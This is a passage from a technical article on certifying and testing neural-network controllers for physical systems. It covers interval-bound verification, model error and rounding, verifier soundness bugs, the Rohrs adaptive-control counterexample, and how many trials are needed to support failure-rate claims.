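In one test of the effect on training, the group used Doyle's plant, whose optimal controller has almost no tolerance for error in the actuator's strength. They trained the same type of REN in two arrangements, one responding to the difference between actual and predicted measurements and the other to the measurements themselves. The first came close to the optimal cost. The second never did, and some of its controllers looked stable over the 100 seconds used in training but diverged in longer runs. The restricted class gave better results here because training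 could not produce unstable controllers. However, training and testing used the same plant model, so the result does not show whether the successful controllers tolerate model error any better than Doyle's.

A second test dealt with model error, using a linear model of a pole on a cart in which the pole's mass could be anything from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. To guarantee stability over this range, the group had to limit the gain of the learned part. The limit was about 200 times looser for a network that reacted to surprises than for one that reacted to measurements, because the learned part affects the surprises much less. The looser limit allowed near-optimal performance at every mass, while the tighter one reduced performance sharply. An unrestricted network added to the same basic controller did well at most masses, but became unstable with light poles in runs longer than those used for training.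 All of these results come from simulation.

### What interval analysis can prove

A class may contain a good controller that a verifier cannot handle. How serious this is depends on both the function and how the network expresses it. For example, the two networks for clip(x) have different interval bounds when x is between −2 and 2. The bounds are −2 to 2 for the original network, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1, and −1 to 1, which is exact, for 1 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(x + 1)).

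Rewriting can even remove the problem that made interval bounds useless for the closed loop, where they lost the link between state and action. The whole one-state closed loop without disturbances is

next x = 0.2x + ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1)

Every term in this formula either increases with x or stays constant, so interval bounds are exact. Initial states between −1 and 1 lead to states between −0.2 and 0.2, whereas the earlier calculation gave ±2.2. Getting this tighter bound required a known plant that was simple enough to combine with its controller by hand.

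*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that for any continuous function f on a bounded, closed set and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box lie within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f. The proof builds the network from small bumps on a grid. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the proof does not yield a practical design. But the result implies that if training produces no accurate network that is easy to verify, either the network was too small or the training method failed.

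Two years later, *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) reported what looks like the opposite result. The paper considers a network that must be negative at −2, positive at 0 and negative at 2, and must keep the same sign around each point out to any radius below 1, where the neighbourhoods would touch. The function 1 − |x| meets these requirements, but interval analysis cannot prove that any ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, meets them for all of these radii.

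One way to write the function is 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For x between −r and r, both neurons have a range of 0 to r. Interval analysis subtracts both maxima, although the neurons can't both reach their maximum at once, and gets a lower bound of 1 − 2r. This proves the sign only for radii below 0.5. Other networks do better, but each must equal zero at both −1 and 1, where the sign changes. Mirman and colleagues proved that when a ReLU network has the same value at two points, the interval bounds include that value on some smaller interval strictly between them. So every network has a radius below 1 at which the proof fails.

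The two theorems are consistent because the 2019 theorem lets the network be chosen after the radius is fixed. For a required radius of 0.99, the theorem with δ = 0.005 gives a network that interval analysis can verify, and for 0.999 it gives another. No single network works for every radius up to the point of contact. A control requirement with some slack needs only the approximate kind of proof, so the impossibility result does not rule out proving it.

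A network can need more layers to be provable than to be correct. Suppose it must output alternating signs at the points 2, 4, 6 and so on, and everywhere within 0.5 of each point. A network with one hidden layer can get all the signs right, but Mirman and colleagues showed that once there are nine points, interval analysis cannot prove this for any such network.

Better bounding methods recover part of what intervals lose. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked which piecewise-linear functions can be written as a network with exact bounds on every box. For functions of one variable, interval bounds can be exact for all monotone functions. Linear bounds of the CROWN type can also be exact for all convex ones, and methods that bound several neurons together can be exact for every piecewise-linear function. With two or more inputs,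 however, no network for even the maximum of x and y gives exact bounds if the verifier treats one neuron at a time. For example, when the maximum is written as y + ReLU(x − y) and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the computed upper bound is 1.5, but the true maximum is 1.

This limit applies to a single pass. If the verifier splits on the neuron, the function equals x in one branch and y in the other, and both bounds are exactly 1. Branch-and-bound can therefore recover the missing precision.

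### Training for a proof

Designers can include the verifier's bounds in training, so that the network learns both to do the task and to be easy to verify. In image classification, where most of this work takes place, training with plain intervals has usually produced better networks than training with tighter bounds. Baader and colleagues cite the explanation that tighter methods make the training objective harder to optimise. Interval training still reduces accuracy. By 2021, on a standard set of small images, the best networks were provably correct on about 60% of images under small perturbations, while ordinary networks classified more than 95% correctly without any guarantee. Networks that are both accurate and nearly provable exist in principle, so much of this gap may come from training.

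In control, the navigation benchmark has already shown that training on sets of states can make a proof much faster. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, tried to make the proven region larger. They worked with a pendulum whose motor can barely hold it horizontal, and with pushes of up to 10% of the motor's limit. The property is a form of dissipativity, which extends the Lyapunov conditions to systems with disturbances. A certificate V must satisfy

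V(end) − V(start) ≤ sum of (γ²·|d|² − |e|²) over the run

where d is the push, e is the pendulum's deviation and γ here is a limit on how strongly the loop amplifies pushes. The verifier also proves that runs never leave the region. The group trained the controller and V with the same kind of counterexample loop as for Lyapunov functions, searching over pushes as well as states, and then used alpha-beta-CROWN for the proof.

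The main result is a proven region 78 times larger than the one a baseline method finds by solving matrix inequalities. The group's comparison shows where the factor of 78 comes from. Areas are in radians times radians per second, and the last column is for a second problem, in which the actuator's effect is uncertain by up to 25%.

| Parts trained | Verifier | Area, with pushes | Area, uncertain actuator |
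|---|---|---|---|
| None | Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| None | alpha-beta-CROWN | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| Certificate | alpha-beta-CROWN | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Certificate and controller | alpha-beta-CROWN | 12.5 | 8.1 |

Changing only the verifier, with the same controller and the same V, accounts for a factor of 51. The baseline replaces the sine in the pendulum's equation and the motor's limit with any functions that stay between two straight lines, so its proof must also cover many plants other than the real one. Training V and the controller together adds a factor of 1.5, of which the controller accounts for only 1.16. The original controller looked hard to trust under the baseline mainly because of the method of proof. The better proof took 9 minutes, compared with 2 seconds for the baseline.

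The property is fairly weak. The group set γ to 100, so the proof allows a deviation, in radians and radians per second, of up to 100 times the push in newton metres. The proof that runs stay in the region is more informative.

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables together with a second network that defines a measure of distance between states. They aimed for a closed loop in which this distance shrinks everywhere in a box of states. At each training step, the software computes guaranteed bounds over the whole box, and a training loss of zero proves that the distance shrinks throughout it. Checking the bounds directly would mean covering 2¹⁰⁰ extreme cases, but a theorem about matrices reduces these to 1,024. Training took under ten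 minutes on a desktop computer with a GPU.

The box is large, covering 20 units in each position coordinate and tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. But the contraction condition applies only while runs stay inside the box, and the group did not prove that they do. In their simulations, some runs left the box and the controller brought them back. The group also gives a simple rule for identifying starting states from which runs are certain to stay close to a planned path. For a quadrotor hovering in the middle of the box, this rule covers only starting states within about 0.056 of the hover state, counting metres, metres per second and radians alike. This set is small because the tilt limits are tight and the new measure of distance can stretch ordinary distances by a factor of seven. A more exact calculation could enlarge it. The method also places no limit on the commands the controller may issue.

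## When a valid proof does not cover the system in service

A proof about a learned controller can be correct and still not apply to the real machine. The proof assumes that the plant follows certain equations, the network computes with exact numbers, the verifier has no bugs, the inputs come from a specified set, and the stated requirement is the right one. Engineers can relax some of these assumptions with a wider proof, but others need a test or a monitor.

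### A plant that differs from its model

The model gap is the difference between the equations in the proof and the system in service. Suppose a verifier has proved, for the one-state example with a = 1.2, that the state returns to the target from every starting value up to 4. If the real plant has a = 1.3, a run from 4 goes to 4.2, 4.46, 4.80 and 5.24, and diverges, because the actuator can now recover only states below 1/0.3, or about 3.33.

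A proof that covers a range of values for a can close this particular gap. If the verifier allows any a from 1.1 to 1.3, it can certify every start below 3.33, but not the starts between 3.33 and 5, which are safe when a is 1.2. Alternatively, a test can narrow the range. Whenever the state is above 1, the next state is ax − 1, so a single measured step from 2 to 1.6 shows that a is 1.3 if no disturbance acted.

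A monitor can make the same comparison during operation, but it must detect the mismatch while the system can still recover. At a state of 2, the model predicts 1.4 and the plant moves to 1.6, which is still recoverable. At a state of 4, the model predicts 3.8 and the plant moves to 4.2. The alarm is correct, but by then no controller with this actuator can bring the state back.

Some errors lie outside any range of a. Suppose every action reaches the plant one step late. Near the target, the closed loop becomes

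next x = 1.2x − (previous x)

If the state and the previous state are both 0.1, the next states are 0.02, −0.076, −0.111, −0.057, 0.042 and 0.108, and the oscillation never dies out. With the delay, the rule u = −clip(1.2x) makes small oscillations grow, even though it takes the model to its target in one step. The gentler rule u = −clip(0.6x) still converges. The delay adds a state variable, the action chosen but not yet applied, which the proof left out. Control engineers call such omitted behaviour unmodelled dynamics.

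### The Rohrs counterexample

The best-known example comes from adaptive control, an older field related to learned control, in which the controller adjusts its own gains while it runs. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe how an adjustment rule from 1958 turned out to cause instability and researchers replaced it with rules derived from Lyapunov functions. By the end of the 1970s, several groups had proved global stability.

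Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that these controllers could still go unstable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of integrations between input and output. Together with the rest of the design, this kept the phase shift in a key part of the loop within 90 degrees at every frequency. Real plants violate this phase limit at high frequencies. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) note that even small extra time constants can break it.

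The test plant in the simulations was

rate of y = −y + 2v

where v follows the command u through a lag about fifteen times faster than the plant. The controller is u = k·r − K·y, where r is the commanded output and the adaptation adjusts both k and K. Without the lag, the loop is stable for every positive K. With the lag, it is unstable once K exceeds about 17. K started at 0.65, so the margin looked ample.

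In one simulation the commanded output was zero and a constant disturbance added 3 to the measured output. The adaptation rule then increases K at a rate equal to the square of the measurement. For a fixed K, the measurement settles at 3/(1 + 2K), which is never zero, so K never stops rising:

rate of K = 9/(1 + 2K)²

By this estimate K passes 17 after about 800 seconds. The simulated output stayed near a steady value for a long time before the loop became unstable, so a ten-minute test would not have revealed the problem. Rohrs and colleagues add that the time to instability varies inversely with the square of the disturbance. A disturbance a tenth as large would therefore take a hundred times as long to cause the same failure.

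The loop could also go unstable much faster. It did so within 20 seconds when the commanded output oscillated at 16.1 radians per second, a frequency at which the lag makes corrections reinforce the error. It did not do so with a slightly larger oscillation at 8 radians per second. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers should use these algorithms only with "safety nets", such as a switch to a backup controller known to be stable.

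Anderson, in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory*, describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. The attempt failed because the replies showed how to repair them. Karl Johan Åström, in a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, blamed the command signal. A constant command carries enough information to determine one gain, but the controller was adjusting two, so they could drift together. A sufficiently strong, slow oscillation in the command determines both. For cases where the designer can't choose the command, Åström advised monitoring how informative it is, and adding small test signals or switching off the adaptation when it is not informative enough.

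Other repairs change the adaptation rule. One adds a leak that pulls the gains back towards zero. In the example above, a leak of 1% of K per second would hold K at about 5.8. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) points out that the leak guarantees only that the state ends up within some distance of the target, a distance that depends on the unknown plant parameter. Another repair, called projection, sets a hard limit on the gains. A limit of 10 would stop K well short of 17. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proved that projection keeps all signals bounded for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes those of the counterexample.

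These proofs are broader but require more knowledge of the plant. To choose the limit of 10, the designer must know enough about the fast dynamics to be sure the loop is stable at that limit. The guarantee is also weaker, because signals can stay bounded without converging to the target.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Most proofs ignore rounding. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) it can represent only even numbers. Rounding therefore removes the 1 from 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in single precision but 1 in double precision. The order of operations also matters, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats. Hardware and software can change the order of additions in a network. *TAO* (2025) lists parallel sums, merged operations and scheduling among the reasons the results of deployed networks vary.

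Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact result, and practically sound if they contain every result the deployed network could produce. They proved that interval bounds are practically sound when the network always adds in one order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. If the order can vary, the results of some sums can fall outside the bounds. Sorting the numbers by size does not reliably give the extreme result, and the researchers suspect that finding the order that does is NP-hard.

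They then tested eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. The test networks recognised handwritten digits, and the group had designed them to behave differently under certain precisions or orders of addition. All eight verifiers caught the easiest dependence on order and four caught a harder one, but none caught the hardest one or the dependence on precision, so none was practically sound. The hardest dependence on order did not cause misbehaviour in any of the eight computing environments the group tried, but a sound verifier would still have to allow for it.

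Because the group built these networks to mislead verifiers, the results don't show how often rounding matters in ordinary ones. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides better evidence, using a certifier that computes in exact fractions and has itself been formally verified. For three ordinary image classifiers, a search found false certificates, but only for input changes of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. It found none at the sizes people normally use, from 0.14 to 0.3. After deliberate changes to the weights that reduced accuracy only slightly, the search refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates at those sizes. The certifier could not distinguish the altered networks from the originals because its calculation leaves out rounding.

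Murray corrects for rounding error by bounding it separately and requiring the network's decision to have that much extra margin. The stricter check loses few certificates on most of the networks tested. Murray proved the method correct in the proof assistant Rocq, but the experiments used a separate program that has no such proof.

In a closed loop, rounding acts like a small disturbance. If it changes the next state by at most a millionth in the one-state example, the provable interval shrinks only from 5 to 4.999995, but someone has to establish the bound of a millionth for the actual network and computer. Tests on one installation may not carry over to another. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found that different implementations within the same software library had different rounding errors, and they had to search for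 failures in each one separately.

Another remedy is to give the network so few possible inputs that a computer can try them all. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, round the inputs to a grid and run the network, as installed, on every grid point. This exhaustive test is also a proof, and floating-point rounding errors cannot invalidate it. One input between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01 takes 1,001 runs, but six inputs with 100 levels each would take a trillion. The test covers only the network's outputs, so the closed loop still needs its own analysis.

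Designers can also use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit, so sums come out the same in any order unless they overflow. Szász and colleagues see this as a possible route to practical soundness. But *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) warns that a proof about the original network gives no guarantee for its fixed-point version, and that methods for real-valued networks don't transfer efficiently. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) therefore gives the verifier exact models of the fixed-point operations.

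Verifying the floating-point program itself is possible in principle, but current tools often fail. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks. In the basic setting, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct answers but also reported 121 violations that did not exist. PeSCo made the more dangerous error of declaring 10 false properties true.

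### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is a large program and can have bugs. In VNN-COMP 2023, the tool Marabou reported proofs for every question in a benchmark of image-processing networks. No other tool could refute them, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to expose such errors. They trained networks to give wrong answers at chosen inputs and right answers at the surrounding inputs, so that ordinary searches would miss the failures. They kept only the failures that strong attacks did not find, which left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. A verifier that reports a proof covering any of these counterexamples must be wrong.

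Alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou all did so. The table covers only network types on which at least one of them failed, and it gives the worse result for tools with two settings.

| Type of network | Planted counterexamples | alpha-beta-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With average pooling | 20 | 10 false proofs | 10 false proofs | 0 |
| With tanh neurons | 18 | 0 | 0 | 10 false proofs |
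| Vision transformer | 20 | 0 | 0 | 19 false proofs |

Zhou and colleagues traced the false proofs in the first row to a software library that both tools use. An average-pooling layer replaces each small patch of an image with its mean. The library correctly handled only patches that do not overlap, and computed wrong bounds without warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed the error. Because the two tools shared this code, their agreement was not independent confirmation. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, though its developers suspect the way it interacts with an external optimisation program.

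No verifier gave a false proof for plain fully connected networks, the most common type in the control examples. This is only partly reassuring, because a benchmark can reveal only the bugs that its questions trigger. The separately checkable proofs that the VNN-COMP organisers want would give stronger assurance, since users would have to trust only the checker. Zhou and colleagues note that existing verifiers with this ability produce proofs only for their own results, so they cannot check other tools' results. Monitoring the machine does not reveal a false proof until the machine enters a situation that the proof wrongly covered.

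### Controllers that use camera images

A verifier needs a defined set of inputs to check. For a distance sensor, the set might be every reading within 0.1 of the true distance, but no comparable description exists for a camera. Even a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions. Nearly all of them look like noise, and there is no known formula for identifying those that a camera could record from a given position. A proof for all images would require the controller to behave sensibly on noise, while a proof limited to small changes to recorded photographs would leave out new shadows, rain and worn paint.

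In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz and colleagues (2022) studied a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images of the runway. They replaced the camera with a generator, a second neural network trained to produce plausible images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus a few numbers that stand for other variation. The generator and controller together form one network with only a few inputs, which existing verifiers can handle. The group used this combined network to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards its centre.

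This guarantee covers every image that the generator can produce. It extends to real flights only if the generator can produce whatever the camera records, or if the controller responds to any missing images as it does to generated ones. Katz and colleagues measured how well the generator reproduces sample images. This test does not prove that the generator covers everything the camera might record, and it provides little evidence about conditions absent from the samples.

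*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems using Composition and Unrolling* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) made the computed sets tighter by joining several steps of the control loop into one large network. For an emergency braking system, this proved some states safe where the earlier method had proved none. However, the proof still uses the generator in place of the camera.

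One can also leave the images out of the proof and assume a limit on the network's error in reading the position. In the one-state example, if the reading is always off by less than 4, no run that starts within 5 of the target ever leaves that range, although it may not settle at the target. But if glare makes the network read a position of 4.5 as −1 in a single frame, the controller pushes in the wrong direction and the state moves to 6.4, too far out for the controller to bring it back.

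A proof that allows for larger reading errors still can't show that the errors will stay within its limit. Showing that requires tests with real images from the conditions where the machine will work. In other conditions, a monitor that rejects unfamiliar images can help, provided that it recognises them and the machine has a safe action that does not depend on the camera.

### The wrong requirement

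Even when the plant, the arithmetic and the inputs all match the proof, the requirement may leave out something important. In the one-state example, the rule u = −clip(2x) brings the state to the target from every start within 5 of it, so a proof of stability succeeds. But from a start of 0.5, the first four commands are −1, 0.8, −0.64 and 0.51, which reverse the motor at every step. Sudden command changes damaged the electronics of the twin-rotor rig described earlier. A valid proof that the voltage stayed within the power board's limits would not have prevented that damage.

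A requirement can also cover too little of the system. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports closed-loop failures in aircraft collision-avoidance networks that researchers had usually studied through open-loop requirements.

Mistakes can also enter when someone translates a requirement into code. Each question in VNN-COMP describes a counterexample to look for, and a tool reports a proof if no input fits the description. If a typing error puts an input's lower limit above its upper limit, no input can fit, and every network passes. Until recently, the tools also differed slightly in how they read these files. Ladner and colleagues explain that the old format lacked a well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser. The 2026 competition introduced a version with a formal grammar and a shared parser, which removes the ambiguity but does not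 ensure that a file states the intended requirement.

A simple safeguard is to run the verifier on a controller known to be bad and check that the controller fails. This catches empty or reversed requirements but not missing ones. Once somebody notices that a limit on command changes is missing, a verifier can prove that a controller respects it and a monitor can enforce it. Until then, people are more likely to discover the omission by running the machine and observing all of its behavior, including behavior the requirements don't cover.

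## Simulation and hardware tests

A hardware test runs the real plant, computer and sensors, so it can reveal effects that a model leaves out. Simulated tests cost less, but they rely on a model and are subject to its errors. For both, the number of tests needed depends mainly on how rare failures must be.

### What a run of successes shows

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent. The probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is at most β, a controller with that failure rate would rarely have passed, so the tester can claim with confidence 1 − β that the true rate is below p. Solving for n gives

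n ≈ ln(1/β)/p

At 95% confidence, β is 0.05 and ln(1/β) is almost exactly 3. A claim of less than 1% therefore takes about 300 tests without a failure. If failures occur, the same reasoning with the binomial distribution gives larger numbers:

| Claim at 95% confidence | Tests if none fail | Tests if one fails | Tests if two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10% of runs fail | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Fewer than 1% of runs fail | 299 | 473 | 628 |
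| Fewer than 0.1% of runs fail | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

The tester must choose a column before starting. Someone who plans 299 tests, sees one failure and then extends the batch to 473 gets a second chance to pass, so the confidence falls below 95%.

In the one-state example with a = 1.3, the state returns to the target only if it starts within 3.33 of it. If the starts follow a standard normal distribution, about 0.086% of them lie outside that range, and a batch of 1,000 tests will contain no failures about 42% of the time. After such a batch, the tester can correctly claim that fewer than 0.3% of runs fail, but will not have seen the controller fail or learned where its safe region ends.

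Even when a controller meets a requirement, it can also be hard to demonstrate this by testing. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, and this controller would complete them all without failing only 8% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the 0.1% limit.

Counting only passes and failures also discards most of the data. As in the earlier example of model error, the tester could learn that a is 1.3 from one accurately measured step without a disturbance, and then calculate the safe region.

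The result also depends on the distribution of starting states. If their standard deviation is 1 in testing but 1.5 in service, the failure rate rises to 2.6%, about 30 times the rate under test conditions.

### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers state failure rates per hour for machines that run continuously. At a constant rate λ, the probability of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ takes about 3/λ hours of testing without a failure. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, that is 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years.

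This figure comes from civil aviation, where it is a limit on catastrophic failure conditions. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why it is reasonable. At this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

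Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a failure probability limit of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take about 114 years to appear, and they note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

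One possible way around this is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which six bug fixes reduced one program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

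Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. For one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while the total test time rose almost twelvefold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so tests run before the fix are weaker evidence of reliability after it. The same applies to retraining a network, which can change all of its weights at once.

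Faster computers have weakened the argument that testing takes too long. Ten thousand simulators, each running at 100 times real speed, would complete 3 billion hours in 125 days. But this would establish the simulator's failure rate, which can be very different from the real one. For normally distributed starting states, a simulator of the one-state plant with a = 1.2 gives a failure rate of 0.00000057. If the real a is 1.3, this is 1,500 times too low. To support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the simulator would have to be accurate about events that nobody has observed.

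### How many trials robot researchers run

Researchers usually use robot experiments to support much more modest claims, but they often run too few trials even for those. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* puts the typical number at 20 to 40. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands with learned controllers. Of these, 89 reported tests on real robots, but 19 of the 89 did not report the number of trials. Among papers that gave a count for each task or condition, the most common count was 10.

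Ten trials say little about a success rate. In *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), the 95% interval for 5 successes out of 10 runs from 24% to 76%, and 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. For 20 successes in 20 trials, Gao and colleagues give a lower limit of 83.2%. This comes from a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% error on each side, so the limit solves

(success rate)²⁰ = 0.025

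The 13.9% upper limit on the failure rate given earlier is one-sided, with the whole 5% error probability on one side, and corresponds to a lower limit of 86.1% on the success rate. Reports should specify whether their limits are one-sided or two-sided.

Comparing two policies takes more trials than measuring one. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of claiming a difference when none exists.

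Testers can reduce the number of runs needed to compare two policies by running both from the same starting conditions. Only the conditions in which one policy succeeds and the other fails then help show which is better. Abuelsamen calculates that distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 70% one takes 57 matched pairs, or 114 runs, if the policies disagree in 30% of conditions. Without matching, it would take 186 runs.

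All of these calculations assume independent trials, but robot trials are often not independent. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of industrial tasks, a robot can carry out one job after another without a reset. The paper points out that each job depends on the state that earlier ones left behind, so counting jobs as separate trials overstates the certainty of the result. A long demonstration has a similar problem. Gao and colleagues describe a learned policy that made espresso for 13 hours, but note that duration alone does not establish how often a robot needs help.

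### Getting more from each trial

A sequential test lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. This needs a special method, because checking an ordinary test after every trial and stopping at the first significant result would produce too many false claims. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present one called N-SCORE. It starts with an evidence score of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by

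1 + ξ·(new policy's result − old policy's result)

Each result lies between 0 and 1, as does ξ, which the method sets using earlier trials. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the score does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop when the score reaches 20 and claim an improvement with at most a 5% risk of error. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight consecutive pairs in which only the new policy succeeded would be enough.

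Snyder and colleagues applied several sequential tests to existing data from five hardware tasks, for which the original researchers had run 500 trials. The best test that used only success and failure would have needed 376 trials. With partial credit for completed steps, N-SCORE would have needed 286 and WSR, an existing general method, 260. Partial credit therefore reduced the number of trials on these tasks, but using N-SCORE instead of WSR did not. The paper's headline saving of 70% comes from simulated tasks. Partial credit also changes what the test compares, since a policy can complete more steps on average and still finish the task less often.

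Another approach uses simulation to reduce the number of hardware trials. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated runs. The tester also runs the real robot in 40 of the same situations, and it succeeds in 28, whereas the simulator predicted 34 successes. The real success rate in those 40 situations is 15 percentage points lower than the simulated rate, so the tester corrects the overall estimate from 80% to 65%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* calculates an interval around such estimates and reports needing 20 to 25% fewer hardware trials.

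How much simulation reduces the need for hardware trials depends on how well the simulator predicts individual outcomes. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real ones. Correcting that simulator's results would give a less precise estimate of the real success rate than using the real trials alone.

### Searching for failures

Most runs in random testing fall under ordinary conditions. A falsifier uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. It usually scores each run by how close it came to a violation, then changes the conditions to bring the next run closer.

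For example, in the earlier one-state system with a = 1.2, a starting state of 3 and pushes of up to 0.5, fewer than 1 run in 30,000 escapes under independent random pushes, but nine pushes of 0.5 in a row cause an escape. A simple search starts with nine pushes of −0.5, changes them to 0.5 one at a time and keeps each change that increases the final state. Every change increases it, so the search finds the failure by its tenth run.

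That failure may be too unlikely to matter. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. A reinforcement-learning or tree-search algorithm chooses the disturbances, and is rewarded for causing a failure and penalized for using improbable disturbances. Suppose the pushes in the example follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.3. The most likely way to bring the state to the edge of escape is a sequence of pushes of about 0.73, 0.61, 0.51 and so on, each smaller than the last by a factor of 1.2. This sequence is about 15 times as likely as nine pushes of 0.5 followed by calm. It shows that early pushes are the most dangerous, because the unstable plant has more time to amplify them.

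Neither search gives a failure rate. Importance sampling does, by drawing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and giving each one less weight to compensate. For the plant with a = 1.3, a tester can draw starts with a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1 and multiply each failure by

3·e^(−4x²/9)

which is the ratio of the true probability density to the one used in the test. About 27% of the runs now fail. After 1,000 runs, the estimate is typically within 0.0001 of the true rate, 0.00086. Ordinary sampling would need about 92,000 runs for the same precision.

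The weights are only as accurate as the assumed distribution of conditions, which is hard to know for a road or a home. Poorly chosen test conditions can also bias the estimate. If the tester draws only positive starting values, the estimate settles at half the true rate, and the tester cannot detect the mistake from the data.

Even a crude search can find failures that standard tests miss. Gao and colleagues report that moving the camera reduced one robot policy's success rate on a simulated benchmark from 95.3% to 16.8%. In another study, changes to objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings reduced success rates from above 90% to zero. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) vary conditions such as camera position in simulation and train a network to estimate which ones are associated with failure. Testers can use such estimates to choose which conditions to try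 next.

A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists, because its score may not indicate where a failure lies. Suppose the one-state network with a = 1.2 has a defect and pushes the wrong way, with u = 1, whenever the state is between 3.40 and 3.41. The next state is then at least 5.08, and the run never returns to the target. A search over starts from −4 to 4 that repeatedly moves to a nearby start with a larger final state can end at 4. A run from 4 passes through 3.8, 3.56 and 3.27, so it skips the defect and returns to the target. A thousand random starts would find the defect about 96% of the time, because several narrow ranges of starts lead into it.

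The formula for runs without failures does not apply here either, because it assumes that the tests are independent draws from the conditions of use, and the tests in a search are chosen to make the controller fail. A thousand failed attempts to break a controller therefore do not show that its failure rate is below 0.3%.

### A drone racer without a stability proof

For some of the most impressive learned controllers, the only evidence of reliability comes from tests. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues built Swift, a drone that races using its own camera and motion sensors (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). They trained its controller in simulation, used a small amount of real flight data to correct the simulator, and then trained the controller further.

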